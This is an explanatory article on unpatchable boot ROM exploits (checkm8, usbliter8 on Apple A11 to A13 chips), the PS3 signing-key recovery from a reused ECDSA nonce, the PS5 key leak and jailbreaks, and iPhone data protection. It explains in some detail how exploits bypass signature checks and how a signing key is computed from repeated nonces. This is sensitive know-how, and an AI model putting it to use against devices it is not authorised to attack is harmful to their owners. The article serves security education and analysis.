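Controlling the boot ROM is not enough to jailbreak a phone, because the boot ROM soon passes control to iBoot, which passes it to the kernel. A group of hackers that included axi0mX, littlelailo and Siguza built a complete jailbreak, checkra1n, on checkm8. Todesco, a member of the group, describes how they kept control through each transfer.

At the end of every boot stage, a short routine resets the processor to a nearly fresh state and jumps to the next stage. The group changed this routine so that it ran their code first. They could change iBoot's routine directly, but the boot ROM's is in read-only memory. They therefore copied the relevant part of the ROM into working memory, altered the copy, and changed the memory map so that the processor read the copy instead of the original.

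The same step repeats until the kernel is in memory and about to start. At that point, anyone who controls the processor can still write to the kernel, because none of the protections Apple spent years adding to stop attackers from changing a running kernel have started yet. Todesco calls the group's changes "pretty old-school" and compares the situation to iOS 8, from 2014.

### Why checkm8 stopped at the A11

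Checkm8 didn't work on newer iPhones, though it's not entirely clear why. Trail of Bits wrote that Apple had patched the vulnerability in the A12 and A13. In remarks to Ars Technica that appear in iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*, axi0mX claimed only to be unable to get the exploit to work on the newer phones. The exploit uses several bugs, including minor ones that give access to the serious one, and Apple had fixed some of them in those phones.

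Apple began selling phones with the A12 in September 2018, a few months after it corrected iBoot, but a chip's boot ROM has to be final well before the phone goes on sale. Apple probably either knew about the mistake earlier than the public fix suggests or had blocked this route of attack for some other reason.

When axi0mX released checkm8, Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 and some iPads and iPods with vulnerable chips. To fix the flaw, Apple would have had to make a new revision of each chip. Trail of Bits thought this unlikely because Apple had not revised the iPhone 4's chip after Hotz's exploit in 2010.

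### A pointer that walks backwards

usbliter8 begins in hardware. An iPhone's USB controller writes incoming data into memory by itself, without going through the processor, a method known as direct memory access (DMA). The boot ROM only has to reserve a buffer and store its address in one of the controller's registers. Paradigm Shift noticed that the controller also uses this register to keep its place. Whenever it writes a packet, it raises the address in the register by the number of bytes it wrote.

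The controller can store three setup packets in a row. When a fourth arrives, it is supposed to go back to the start of the buffer and write over the first. Under the USB standard every setup packet is exactly 8 bytes long, so three of them take up 24 bytes, and the controller finds the start of the buffer by subtracting 24 from its current position. If the buffer starts at address *B*, the result is correct:

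*B* + (3 × 8) − 24 = *B*.

But the controller also accepts setup packets that are too short. It stores data in units of 4 bytes, so a packet of 4 bytes or less moves the pointer forward by only 4. When the fourth packet arrives, the controller subtracts 24 all the same:

*B* + (3 × 4) − 24 = *B* − 12.

It therefore writes the fourth packet 12 bytes before the start of the buffer, into memory used for something else. That packet takes up 4 of the 12 bytes, and the fifth and sixth fill the rest. When the seventh arrives, the pointer moves back again, to *B* − 24. After *n* rounds it has reached *B* − 12*n*, so a hundred rounds take it back 1,200 bytes. Each round writes 12 bytes right below the previous ones, so the attacker can replace everything between the pointer and the buffer.

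The Switch's boot ROM used a length supplied by the computer without checking it. Apple's USB controller adds the actual size of each packet as it moves forward, but when it moves back, it subtracts as if every packet had the proper size. The mistake is hard to spot because a computer that follows the USB standard never triggers it. Apple also couldn't have found it by reading its boot ROM code, because the subtraction isn't in that code.

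Paradigm Shift believes the bug is inherent in the Synopsys controller and could be present in many other devices. The bug is dangerous only if the surrounding software and hardware allow the stray pointer to cause harm.

### What separates neighbouring chips

A single protective measure is enough to stop usbliter8. The A12 and A13 are vulnerable because they have none of the measures that protected the Apple chips before and after them.

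| Chip | checkm8 | usbliter8 | What decides the outcome for usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | Works | Does not work | The USB driver resets the pointer after every packet |
| A12 | Does not work | Works | The memory guard lets everything through |
| A13 | Does not work | Works, with more steps | As on the A12, but the boot ROM signs return addresses |
| A14 and later | Does not work | Apparently does not work | The memory guard appears to be set up correctly |

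The A11 is safe because its boot ROM's USB code writes the buffer's starting address back into the register each time a packet arrives, rather than relying on the hardware to keep the pointer from drifting. The controller is meant to return to the start by itself, so this write should be unnecessary, and Apple's engineers may have dropped it from later versions for that reason.

The A14 appears to be safe for a different reason, which is how its memory guard is configured. This guard, called DART, sits between main memory and devices like the USB controller in Apple's chips and decides which addresses each device may use. A correctly configured guard would give the USB controller access to its buffer and little else, so it would block writes through a pointer that had left the buffer. In the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13, the guard for USB is in bypass mode, which lets every access through,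 so the controller can write anywhere in the boot ROM's working memory.

A newer chip is not always safer. When Apple moved from the A11 to the A12, it fixed the flaw that checkm8 exploits and, at about the same time, introduced the one that usbliter8 exploits. Someone comparing the two chips in 2019 would have had good reason to prefer the A12.

The guard on the A14 is also the stronger protection, because restricting the controller to its own buffer limits the damage from any mistake in the controller, including those nobody has found yet. Resetting the pointer deals with only one bug, which somebody has to know about or avoid by luck. The boot ROM configures this buffer restriction, so Apple couldn't correct the configuration on phones it had already sold.

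### What pointer authentication cost the attackers

On the A12, the controller's buffer lies shortly after the stack of the task that handles USB, so the pointer soon reaches that stack as it moves backward through memory. The attacker overwrites a return address there. The next time the boot ROM switches to the USB task, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose, much as it does on the Switch.

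The A13's boot ROM defends against this with pointer authentication. Before the processor stores a return address on the stack, it computes a short code from the address and a secret key and puts the code in unused bits of the address. When it reads the address back, it recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one. An attacker can still overwrite the address but doesn't know the key, so the forged address fails the check.

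Paradigm Shift found that the A13's boot ROM appears to sign only the return addresses on the stack, not the other addresses that the processor jumps to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (2026), the attackers overwrote the address of an interrupt handler, the function that the processor runs when a piece of hardware sends it a signal. They needed several steps to get that far without crashing the phone.

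On the A13, a block of data that describes the memory guard sits right before the USB buffer. The boot ROM uses this data to clean up when it leaves DFU, so an attacker who has changed it can influence where the cleanup code writes. The code can only write zeros to one place and the number 15 to another, and only once, but the attackers found a use for both values.

The attackers used the zeros to erase the boot ROM's record of where the damaged block is. Otherwise, the boot ROM would try to free the block, detect a checksum mismatch and panic, meaning make a deliberate emergency stop. They also wrote the number 15 into a counter of past panics. The boot ROM normally restarts the phone after a panic, but once the counter has reached three, it enters an endless loop instead. The loop preserves the phone's memory, including everything the attackers had prepared, which a restart would erase.

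Another difficulty is that the attack damages the record that holds the USB task's saved state while the task is asleep. The attackers therefore write to memory while the task is awake. When it goes back to sleep, the boot ROM saves the correct values over the damaged ones.

All this made the exploit fragile. Paradigm Shift warns in the notes to its published code, *usbliter8*, that even unrelated changes to the program can make the exploit less reliable by disturbing its timing. The exploit is also unstable on an older model of the circuit board's processor, which doesn't work against the A13 at all.

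Pointer authentication clearly made the attack harder to develop, but the developers did most of the extra work, and they only had to do it once. The finished exploit runs in 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, and the person using it doesn't need to understand how it works. In phone software that receives updates, a defence that adds months of work for attackers is valuable even if they eventually succeed, because the vendor can then fix the bug and make them start over. The vendor can't do that with a boot ROM. Pointer authentication also covered too little. If the A13's boot ROM had signed the addresses of its interrupt handlers as well, the attackers would have needed another way in.

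### The two exploits side by side

| | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Outdated pointer and a memory leak, both in Apple's code | Wrong subtraction in the USB controller, with the memory guard in bypass mode |
| Equipment | A computer and a cable; a microcontroller for the A5 | A microcontroller board that generates USB signals itself |
| Persistence | None; the user repeats it at every boot | None; the user repeats it at every boot |
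| Disclosure | Free public release, over a year after Apple fixed the same bug in iBoot | Public release after coordination with Apple |

The two exploits need different equipment because they rely on different flaws. checkm8 needs a transfer that breaks off early, which a computer can produce with some effort. usbliter8 needs setup packets of an illegal length. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), a comparison by a maker of forensic software, explains that an ordinary USB controller cannot send these packets. The controller built into the microcontroller can't either, so the exploit has to bypass it and produce the electrical signals on the USB wires directly, bit by bit.

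The boards are standard hobbyist products, such as the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, and Paradigm Shift supplies ready-made software for four models. The user puts the phone into DFU mode while it is connected to a computer, moves the cable to the board for a few seconds and then moves it back. This is a nuisance for someone who has to do it at every start, but hardly an obstacle for a laboratory or a determined thief.

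Both exploits are tethered, meaning they must be run again after each restart. In an Ars Technica interview reprinted by Zeus News, axi0mX pointed out that someone in full control of a phone could still make other changes before it restarts. Neither exploit by itself takes over the Secure Enclave, which guards the owner's data.

As first published, usbliter8 let users do less than checkm8 did. It could only switch on the debugging interface and start a boot loader that the user had already decrypted and unpacked. The first requires special hardware and software, and Elcomsoft knew of no publicly available tools for it, at least on the A13. The second doesn't work with the usual programs for restoring iPhones, including Apple's own.

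Elcomsoft closed most of this gap for the A12 within four weeks. In July 2026 it published a modified version that can read and write memory, run functions in the boot ROM and use the phone's encryption hardware. This version also makes the boot ROM accept unsigned software, using the same trick that Todesco described for checkm8. It copies the part of the ROM that checks signatures, disables the check in the copy and points the processor to the copy, so the phone treats altered software exactly as it treats Apple's.

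The company said it released its work because programs written for one version of the exploit don't run with another, and it wanted everyone to adopt a common version before several incompatible ones were in circulation. At the time of the release, its additions did not cover the A13, so that chip, which was harder to exploit, still had some advantage over the A12.

axi0mX, an individual, released checkm8 for free and described it as a tool for researchers and developers. Apple did not answer The Register's request for comment. The bug probably didn't surprise the company, since it had fixed the same mistake in iBoot the year before.

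*A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door* (Belic, 2026) reports that Paradigm Shift sells hacking tools to government agencies, so the company could have kept the exploit for its customers. Instead, it shared its findings with Apple's security team and coordinated the publication date, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. The company said it wanted to document what this class of hardware bug can do. The decision may have been easier because the phones came out in 2018 and 2019, and an exploit loses commercial value as people replace the devices it works on. By contrast, checkm8 appeared while Apple was still selling phones that were vulnerable to it.

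As with the Switch, the vendor could not repair devices already sold, even with advance notice. Paradigm Shift tells owners of the affected devices that moving to newer hardware is the most effective protection. Trail of Bits gave the same advice in 2019, when it urged journalists, activists and politicians to get an iPhone with an A12 or later chip, which at the time meant an A12 or A13.

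## How did Sony lose the PS3's signing keys, and how does the PS5 key leak differ?

On the PlayStation 3, outsiders learned to sign software as Sony, whereas the Switch and iPhone exploits only get around signature checks. In December 2010 fail0verflow, the group that later published ShofEL2, announced that it had calculated Sony's secret signing keys. Sony had used the same secret number for multiple signatures, and two such signatures are enough to calculate the key with ordinary algebra.

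On December 31, 2025, what appeared to be keys from the PS5's boot ROM leaked. If they are genuine, they only help people read Sony's software, whereas the PS3 keys let people replace it. Some news outlets nevertheless treated the leak as a disaster comparable to the loss of the PS3 keys.

### Two loaders that Sony could not replace

The PS3's main chip, the Cell, has one main processor and several smaller ones. A smaller processor can run in isolation, so the rest of the chip cannot access its memory except for an 8-kilobyte window for passing data in and out. Sony ran its loaders, the programs that decrypt and verify other software, in isolation to hide their keys even from someone who had taken over the main processor.

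On December 29, 2010, four members of fail0verflow described the PS3's boot stages at the Chaos Communication Congress. The table below follows the one in *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) but omits one minor module.

| Program | Job | Processor | Updateable | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | Starts lv0 | Isolated | No | No |
| lv0 | Starts lv1 | Main | Yes | No |
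| metldr | Runs the other loaders | Isolated | No | No |
| lv1ldr | Decrypts lv1 | Isolated | Yes | No |
| lv1 | Hypervisor, which supervises the kernel | Main | Yes | No |
| isoldr | Decrypts security modules | Isolated | Yes | No |
| lv2ldr | Decrypts lv2 | Isolated | Yes | No |
| lv2 | Kernel | Main | Yes | Yes |
| appldr | Decrypts games | Isolated | Yes | Yes |
| Games | | Main | Yes | Yes |

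A program is updateable if Sony can send out a new version, and revocable if Sony can make consoles refuse an old one. Many of the programs are updateable but not revocable. If Sony fixes a bug in lv2ldr, for example, the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it and the console will run it.

Sony could neither update nor revoke bootldr and metldr, so in a console already sold they were as permanent as a boot ROM. The whole system starts from bootldr, and all the other loaders pass through metldr.

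### How a revocation list gave up the decryption keys

Before the talk, a USB device called PSJailbreak had already broken part of the PS3's protection. It imitated a hub with several devices attached, and their false descriptions corrupted the kernel's memory so that it ran the attacker's code. Sony fixed this bug with an update. The hypervisor and the isolated loaders had remained secure, but this did little to prevent piracy because the hypervisor never checked whether the kernel or the games were genuine.

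Control of the kernel also let fail0verflow send one of Sony's encrypted programs to the isolated processor and get it back decrypted. bushing and colleagues concluded that hiding the code had become pointless, but they still wanted the keys, which never left the isolated memory.

Attackers got the keys through the code that handles revocation. Before lv2ldr started the kernel, it copied a list of revoked programs into its own isolated memory from shared memory, which the main processor could write to. The list included a field for its length, and lv2ldr copied that many bytes without checking whether they would fit. An attacker who controlled the main processor could supply a list with a false length, so that the copy ran past the end of its buffer and replaced lv2ldr's code with the attacker's. That code ran inside the isolated processor, where it could read the keys.

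The Switch's boot ROM has the same kind of bug, a copy whose length is set by outside input. Sony could update the PS3 program that contained the bug, but this made little difference because Sony couldn't revoke the faulty lv2ldr. The presenters said that the PS3 bug alone had broken the chain of trust on every console sold.

The keys they extracted are for AES, a symmetric cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. With them, the group could decrypt Sony's files on an ordinary computer. It could also encrypt files in the console's format, but the console would reject an altered program because the signature would be wrong.

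### How Sony's signatures work

A PS3 program file stores its signature in an encrypted block, so nobody could study Sony's signatures without the decryption keys. Once fail0verflow could read the signatures, it noticed that some shared half their digits.

Sony signed with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A fixed starting point *G* is public. The vendor picks a secret number *k*, the signing key, and adds together *k* copies of *G* to get the point *Q* = *kG*, the verification key. Calculating *Q* from *k* is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *k* from *Q* when the numbers are large enough.

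To sign a program, the vendor computes its hash *e* and picks a second secret number *m*, which has to be random and new for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers:

*R* = the horizontal coordinate of the point *mG*

*S* = (*e* + *kR*)/*m*

All arithmetic with these numbers is modulo a fixed number *N*, as in the earlier RSA example. Dividing by *m* means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *m*.

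The console doesn't know *k* or *m*, but it can check the signature using *Q*. It calculates

(*e*/*S*)*G* + (*R*/*S*)*Q* = ((*e* + *kR*)/*S*)*G* = *mG*

and tests whether the horizontal coordinate of the result is *R*. If anyone has changed the program, *e* is different and the test fails.

### How one repeated number reveals the signing key

An outsider who has the program and its signature knows *e*, *R* and *S* in the formula for *S*, but not *k* or *m*. With two unknowns, the equation has many solutions. Collecting more signatures doesn't help if the vendor uses a new *m* for each one, because each signature then adds another unknown.

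Sony used the same *m* again. Since *R* depends only on *m*, it stays the same too, so anyone who compares the two signatures can see the mistake. The outsider now has two equations with the same two unknowns:

*S*₁ = (*e*₁ + *kR*)/*m*

*S*₂ = (*e*₂ + *kR*)/*m*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *kR*, which appears in both:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/*m*

Everything here is known except *m*, so

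*m* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/(*S*₁ − *S*₂).

With *m* known, either signature gives the signing key:

*k* = (*mS*₁ − *e*₁)/*R*

An example with small numbers shows that the result is exact. *N* is 101, so every value is the remainder after dividing by 101. The vendor's signing key is *k* = 37, and the number it wrongly uses twice is *m* = 53. *R* is given as 29, because calculating it would require an actual curve. The two programs' hashes are *e*₁ = 17 and *e*₂ = 88.

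The vendor first calculates *kR* = 37 × 29 = 1,073, which leaves a remainder of 63. The inverse of 53 is 61, because 53 × 61 = 3,233 = 32 × 101 + 1. The signatures are therefore

*S*₁ = (17 + 63) × 61 = 4,880, which leaves 32

*S*₂ = (88 + 63) × 61 = 9,211, which leaves 20.

An outsider sees the two hashes and the signatures (29, 32) and (29, 20). The difference between the hashes is 17 − 88 = −71, which is the same as 30 modulo 101, and the difference between *S*₁ and *S*₂ is 12. The inverse of 12 is 59, so

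*m* = 30 × 59 = 1,770, which leaves 53.

The inverse of 29 is 7, so

*k* = (53 × 32 − 17) × 7 = 11,753, which leaves 37.

The outsider has recovered both secrets and can now sign anything. If their program's hash is 40, they calculate *S* = (40 + 63) × 61 = 6,283, which leaves a remainder of 21. The signature (29, 21) is as valid as one the vendor made. A real *N* has dozens of digits, so guessing *k* is hopeless, but a computer can still do the calculation above almost instantly.

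An attacker on the PS3 needs both a signing key to produce a valid signature and an AES key to encrypt the finished file so that the console can decrypt it.

### An error at Sony's signing desk

The fault in this part of the attack was in Sony's signing program, which ran on its own premises, as cryptographers noted in the newsgroup discussion that Grieu (2010) started under the title *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*. Nobody could have found it by examining the chip's design, because the PS3 checked signatures with the right formula and accepted only those that matched the verification key.

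How Sony made the mistake is less clear. One participant, Tom St Denis, supposed that Sony had failed to initialise its random number generator. Another, Jean-Marc Desperrier, quoted an observation that each type of loader had its own *m*, with no pattern among them, and that this *m* stayed the same across versions of that loader. This looks more like a stored value than the output of a broken generator. ECDSA uses several fixed numbers, such as those that define the curve, and someone at Sony may have thought that *m* was another and saved it with the key.

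A simple test would have caught this. St Denis advised generating two signatures in a row and being suspicious if the output is the same. On Sony's system, the signatures for two different programs would have had identical values of *R*.

The participants disagreed about whether ECDSA was partly to blame. St Denis said the choice of algorithm had nothing to do with it. Peter Gutmann called ECDSA and its relatives "extremely brittle", with many subtle problems that implementers must work around, and thought RSA had far fewer. Grieu pointed out that RSA can fail in a similar way, since one calculation error during signing can reveal the private key if the signer uses a common shortcut. Sony clearly broke a basic rule, but Gutmann's concern is reasonable because a vendor has to sign software for as long as it supports a console, and repeating a single number in that period can reveal its ECDSA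 key.

Merely avoiding repeats isn't enough either. Suppose Sony had started from a secret number and added 1 for each signature. An outsider who guessed this would have

*S*₁*m* = *e*₁ + *kR*₁

*S*₂(*m* + 1) = *e*₂ + *kR*₂,

which is again two equations with two unknowns. Grieu warned that any known relation between the secret numbers can be fatal. According to Desperrier, it can be enough for outsiders to predict a few bits of each number, if they have many signatures to work with.

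The standard remedy is a deterministic nonce. A nonce is a number that a signer uses only once, in this case *m*. The signing program computes *m* from the signing key and the program's hash instead of drawing it at random, using a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Different programs then get unrelated values of *m*. Signing the same program twice produces the same signature, so an outsider learns nothing new. The signer no longer needs a good random number generator when signing, and engineers can test the code because the correct output is predictable.

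### Why Sony could not take the keys back

Sony could have corrected its signing program quickly, and every later signature would have been sound. But outsiders could still compute the private key *k* from two of the old signatures, which were already in people's consoles and downloaded updates. Once outsiders know *k*, the only solution is for consoles to stop trusting the matching verification key.

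Sony could replace the key that verifies the PS3's kernel by sending out a new lv2ldr with a new verification key and signing future kernels to match. But the key that verifies lv2ldr is in metldr, which nobody could change, and the key that verifies lv0 is in bootldr. Because of this design, if the mistake in Sony's offices let outsiders recover a signing key for either of those checks, they could use it on consoles already sold for as long as those consoles lasted.

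Unlike Sony, Nintendo kept its signing key secret, but the Wii's early software checked signatures incorrectly. St Denis recalled that it used a function that stops at the first zero to compare part of a signature, so forgers only had to search for values that began with a zero. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2012), called Nintendo's mistake more obviously stupid but Sony's much worse, because a vendor can fix a faulty comparison but can't make a leaked master key secret again.

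On the day of the talk, fail0verflow had not yet demonstrated its result. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* reports that the group planned to release its tools in January 2011 and expected them to allow Linux on every PS3 ever sold. Sony had removed official Linux support earlier in 2010. Engadget found the demonstration video that followed "a bit underwhelming".

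### A second PS3 leak in 2012

Sony responded with new firmware, and in October 2012 another key became public, this time extracted from the console by hackers. Chris W, a reader of Schneier on Security, compared the process to peeling an onion. Sony's updates were encrypted and signed, so attackers had to decrypt a layer before they could see its signatures and exploit the repeated number. Each time they broke a layer, Sony could counter by updating the one beneath it.

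By that account, the October 2012 key ended the sequence. Another reader, Chris Jefferson, thought it broke the last level that Sony could update remotely. That would be lv0 in fail0verflow's table, since the only level beneath it is bootldr, which Sony couldn't replace. These comments come from readers, not the people who found the key, but they fit the structure of the boot chain.

The case also shows how a decryption key can lead to a signing key. Encryption had been hiding Sony's faulty signatures. If Sony had signed correctly, someone with the decryption key could have read the signatures but not used them to recover the signing key.

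One commenter claimed that hackers had known the key for about a year and that it came out only to stop others from selling piracy products based on it. If so, this is similar to the reason Temkin gave for releasing the Switch exploit ahead of Team Xecuter's modchip.

### The last PS3 models

Sony changed the hardware of later PS3s, and the signing keys did not give hackers the same access to them. Hackers were still working on these models in 2026. Time Extension's *History In The Making* (2026) describes a modification for the Super Slim, the 3000-series Slim and late units of the 2500 series. The modification uses a Raspberry Pi Pico to inject data into the console's memory. The result is close to full custom firmware (a modified version of Sony's system software), and Sony cannot block it with an update.

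In September 2026 a group led by the hacker zecoxao extracted the key of lv0ldr, also called bootldr. *PlayStation 3 держалась 20 лет, но всё же пала* (MPAK, 2026) reports that part of the Cell chip can leave small fragments of confidential data behind after a security operation. The console is supposed to erase these fragments before anything else can read them, but it doesn't erase them completely.

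MPAK writes that this may make full custom firmware possible on the 3000-series Slim and the Super Slim. That is plausible but not certain. A console only needs to check signatures, so a key found inside it is presumably for decryption. To run altered firmware without extra hardware, hackers would also need a signing key or a bug in the code they can now read. People were still extracting keys from the PS3 20 years after its 2006 release, which shows how long a secret inside a chip can remain worth attacking.

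### Reading and signing

The difference between the two kinds of key is the main thing to understand about the PS5 leak.

| | Decryption key | Signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In every console | Only with the vendor |
| Lets people read the vendor's boot code | Yes | No |
| Lets people make altered code that the console accepts | No | Yes, if they can also encrypt it |
| How outsiders can get it | By attacking a console | From faulty signatures, or by theft from the vendor |
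| What it is worth if the rest of the design is sound | Makes it easier to look for bugs | Control of every console that trusts the key |

In November 2021, fail0verflow had already announced that it had all of the PS5's symmetric root keys. Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone* quotes the group as saying that people could obtain all of them from software, including the key unique to each console.

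Ars Technica at first misunderstood what these keys could do and later corrected its article. The corrected version, which appears in Packet Storm's *Hacking Group Claims It Found Encryption Keys Needed To Unlock PS5*, explains that nobody seemed to have found the private keys for authentication, which probably aren't on the console. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2022) makes the same distinction, but warns that the lack of further news doesn't mean the discovery was harmless.

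Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, connected the PS5 hack to a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about smart cards and other devices that contain secrets their holders are not supposed to learn. He doubted that anyone can make a system hack-proof when hackers physically possess it. His doubt applies fully to decryption keys, which have to be in the console. Signing keys do not have to be there, and Sony lost the PS3's only because its signatures revealed them.

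### What came out on December 31, 2025

The leaked values spread through a public wiki for PlayStation developers and private chat servers on New Year's Eve. Most news reports relied on one blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which called them the "Level 0" keys of the PS5's boot ROM, so the number of reports is weak evidence that the keys are genuine. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* called the leak alleged and noted that Sony had made no statement.

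How the keys got out is also known only from reports. TechSpot says The CyberSec Guru traced the leak to two well-known figures in console hacking. In the forum thread *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (gloxkiqcza, 2026), a commenter called bri3d wrote that hackers had read the console's boot code by fault injection. According to bri3d, they glitched the chip into a test mode that skips secure boot and loads code from an external memory chip, which they replaced with an emulator. If so, the keys were extracted from the hardware without a break-in at Sony.

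Several articles confused decrypting the PS5's boot loader with verifying it. Tom's Hardware wrote that the boot ROM uses the leaked keys to check that the boot loader is valid, and that hackers could use them to decrypt and study it. Notebookcheck also described the keys as verifying the boot loader. Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, went further, writing that decrypting the boot loader lets hackers control what the machine runs. He considered the console essentially cracked and expected custom firmware soon.

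The leaked PS5 values are most likely decryption keys, or seeds from which the chip computes such keys. Leaked verification keys would do no harm, and there is no reason to store a signing key in a console's boot ROM. If the values are seeds, people may also need secrets from a console's fuses before they can decrypt anything.

The leak is permanent in the sense that Sony cannot change what it fixed in chips already sold. A commenter in gloxkiqcza's thread noted that it would be incredibly expensive to give each console different keys in the mask ROM, which is built into the silicon at the factory. Spare decryption keys would probably not have helped much, because someone who can extract one from a chip can often extract the others too. A spare verification key is more useful, because the vendor can keep the matching signing key locked away until it is needed.

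The CyberSec Guru called the leak "unpatchable", which is accurate for the keys but misleading about their effect, because an altered boot loader would still fail the PS5's signature check. The danger is that people who can read the boot code will find a bug in it, as happened with the Tegra X1 and X2. Sony could fix a bug in the boot loader with an update, but not one in the boot ROM.

### The PS5 jailbreaks of 2026

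By late 2026 the PS5 had a widely usable jailbreak, but it doesn't appear to have come from the leaked keys. In September a hacker called Jordy announced two use-after-free bugs, the same class of mistake as in checkm8. According to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026), Jordy had reported them through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, but received no reward because someone else had reported them first. Jordy then said an exploit would come out soon.

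A jailbreak called Relapse followed at the end of the month. Connor's *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* (2026) reports that it works on firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60 on the PS5 and PS5 Pro. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) adds that Relapse already ran the latest games.

Parreno thought the coming jailbreak could be as substantial as Fusée Gelée was for the Switch. It may be for owners who keep their consoles on old firmware, but Fusée Gelée works on a vulnerable Switch whatever its firmware version. Relapse works only up to firmware 13.60, which suggests that it depends on software Sony can change, since a break in the PS5's root of trust would not normally be limited to certain firmware versions.

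On October 20, 2026, SecurityDog (2026), in *PS5 Firmware 14.10 zeigt Debug Settings, was heißt das für GTA 6?*, described a twelve-second video by the developer Gezine that shows a PS5 on newer firmware, version 14.10, with a settings menu that Sony reserves for development hardware. Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, took the video as evidence of an apparent kernel exploit. Gezine said the method was not Relapse and kept it private. The earlier way of copying game files off the console no longer seemed to work on the 14 series, and Gezine suspected that hackers would also need a hypervisor exploit.

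Gezine would not need a hypervisor exploit if the leaked keys had given control of the boot chain, because code that runs earlier can replace the hypervisor. The keys may still have helped people study the console, and someone may yet use them to find a boot ROM bug. As of October 2026, though, the known jailbreaks depended on the firmware version.

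## Does a broken boot ROM expose the owner's data?

On an iPhone, a broken boot ROM mostly doesn't expose the owner's data. checkm8 and usbliter8 give an attacker control of the main processor, but that processor can't decrypt the owner's files by itself. The keys depend on the passcode and on a secret inside the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the keys. But on the Switch, control of the boot ROM was enough to read every secret in the chip.

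An attacker who has the phone can still read data that the passcode doesn't protect, and can attack the Secure Enclave in ways that an ordinary app can't. They can also load altered software and return the phone, hoping that its owner will unlock it.

### From the passcode to an open file

According to *Data Protection overview* in Apple's Platform Security guide, an iPhone creates a new 256-bit key for every file. A hardware unit called the AES Engine uses this key to encrypt the file as the phone writes it to storage. To store the key safely, the phone encrypts (or "wraps") it with a class key, which all files with the same level of protection share.

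Opening a file on a locked phone works like this:

1. The owner types the passcode. The Secure Enclave combines it with the UID, the unique secret in its fuses, and uses the result to unlock the class keys.
2. The phone decrypts the file's metadata, which contains the wrapped file key and the name of the file's class.
3. The Secure Enclave unwraps the file key with the class key.
4. The Secure Enclave wraps the file key again, this time with a temporary key that it shares with the AES Engine until the next restart, and sends it to the main processor.
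5. The main processor passes the wrapped key to the AES Engine, which unwraps it and decrypts the file as it comes out of storage.

Apple designed this procedure so that an unwrapped file key never reaches the main processor. An attacker who controls the main processor of an unlocked phone can still have files decrypted, just as iOS does. On a locked phone, they need the passcode to decrypt most files.

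The app that creates a file chooses its class. The four classes in Apple's *Data Protection classes* differ in when the phone can open the file:

| Class | When the phone can open the file | What protects the class key |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only while the phone is unlocked | Passcode and UID |
| B | As class A, but a file already open stays usable, and apps can write new files while the phone is locked | Passcode and UID |
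| C | From the first unlock after a restart until the next restart | Passcode and UID |
| D | Whenever the phone is on | UID only |

Class C is the default for third-party apps. Class D files are encrypted too, but the phone holds everything it needs to decrypt them.

### Why the attacker gets only ten guesses

iPhones before the 5s had no Secure Enclave. In 2013, Trail of Bits used the previous boot ROM exploit to access user data by trying one passcode after another. Anyone who controlled the main processor could do this, because no other part of the phone counted the attempts.

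Attackers can't speed up the guessing by copying the encrypted storage to a faster computer, because every guess needs the UID, which never leaves the phone. Apple also makes the calculation slow on purpose. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* puts one attempt at about 80 milliseconds. A passcode of six lowercase letters and digits has 36⁶ possible values, so trying them all would take

36⁶ × 0.08 seconds ≈ 174 million seconds,

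or about five and a half years. But at the same speed an attacker could try every six-digit number in about 22 hours and every four-digit number in 13 minutes.

Short numeric passcodes are safe only because the Secure Enclave also limits the number of attempts. It imposes a one-minute delay after the fourth wrong passcode, rising to eight hours after the ninth, and disables the phone after the tenth. Restarting the phone during a delay restarts the timer. An attacker who controls the main processor can't remove these limits, because the Secure Enclave enforces them.

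Ten random guesses at a six-digit passcode have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, though an attacker's odds are better if the owner chose a birthday. When checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits advised people to switch to a long passcode with letters, which would still protect them if someone found a way around the limits on guessing.

### What a restart erases

Both exploits work only in DFU mode, and a phone has to restart to enter it. The restart clears the class keys from memory. If the owner unlocked the phone in the morning and the police seize it at noon, iOS can read its class C files until an examiner restarts the phone to run the exploit. Forensic examiners call the two states AFU (after first unlock) and BFU (before first unlock), and boot ROM exploits always begin in BFU, the less useful one.

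Because both exploits are tethered, a later restart also clears the attacker's code and any altered kernel from memory.

According to Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack*, iPhones running iOS 18 or later restart automatically if they stay locked for a long time. A phone left untouched in an evidence room will therefore eventually return to the BFU state.

### Keys that the Secure Enclave withholds after recovery mode

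Apple also makes some keys unavailable when a phone has started through recovery mode, as *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains. From the A10 onward, the Secure Enclave includes an extra bit when it derives a key from the UID. It sets the bit for keys that require the passcode and clears it for keys that don't. Changing the bit changes the key, so even the correct passcode won't unlock the data if the bit is wrong.

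On the A12, the Secure Enclave's boot ROM locks the passcode lock bit if the main processor has entered DFU or Recovery mode, and no software can then change it. If the lock works as designed, even someone who knows the passcode can't decrypt the files the passcode protects until the phone has restarted normally.

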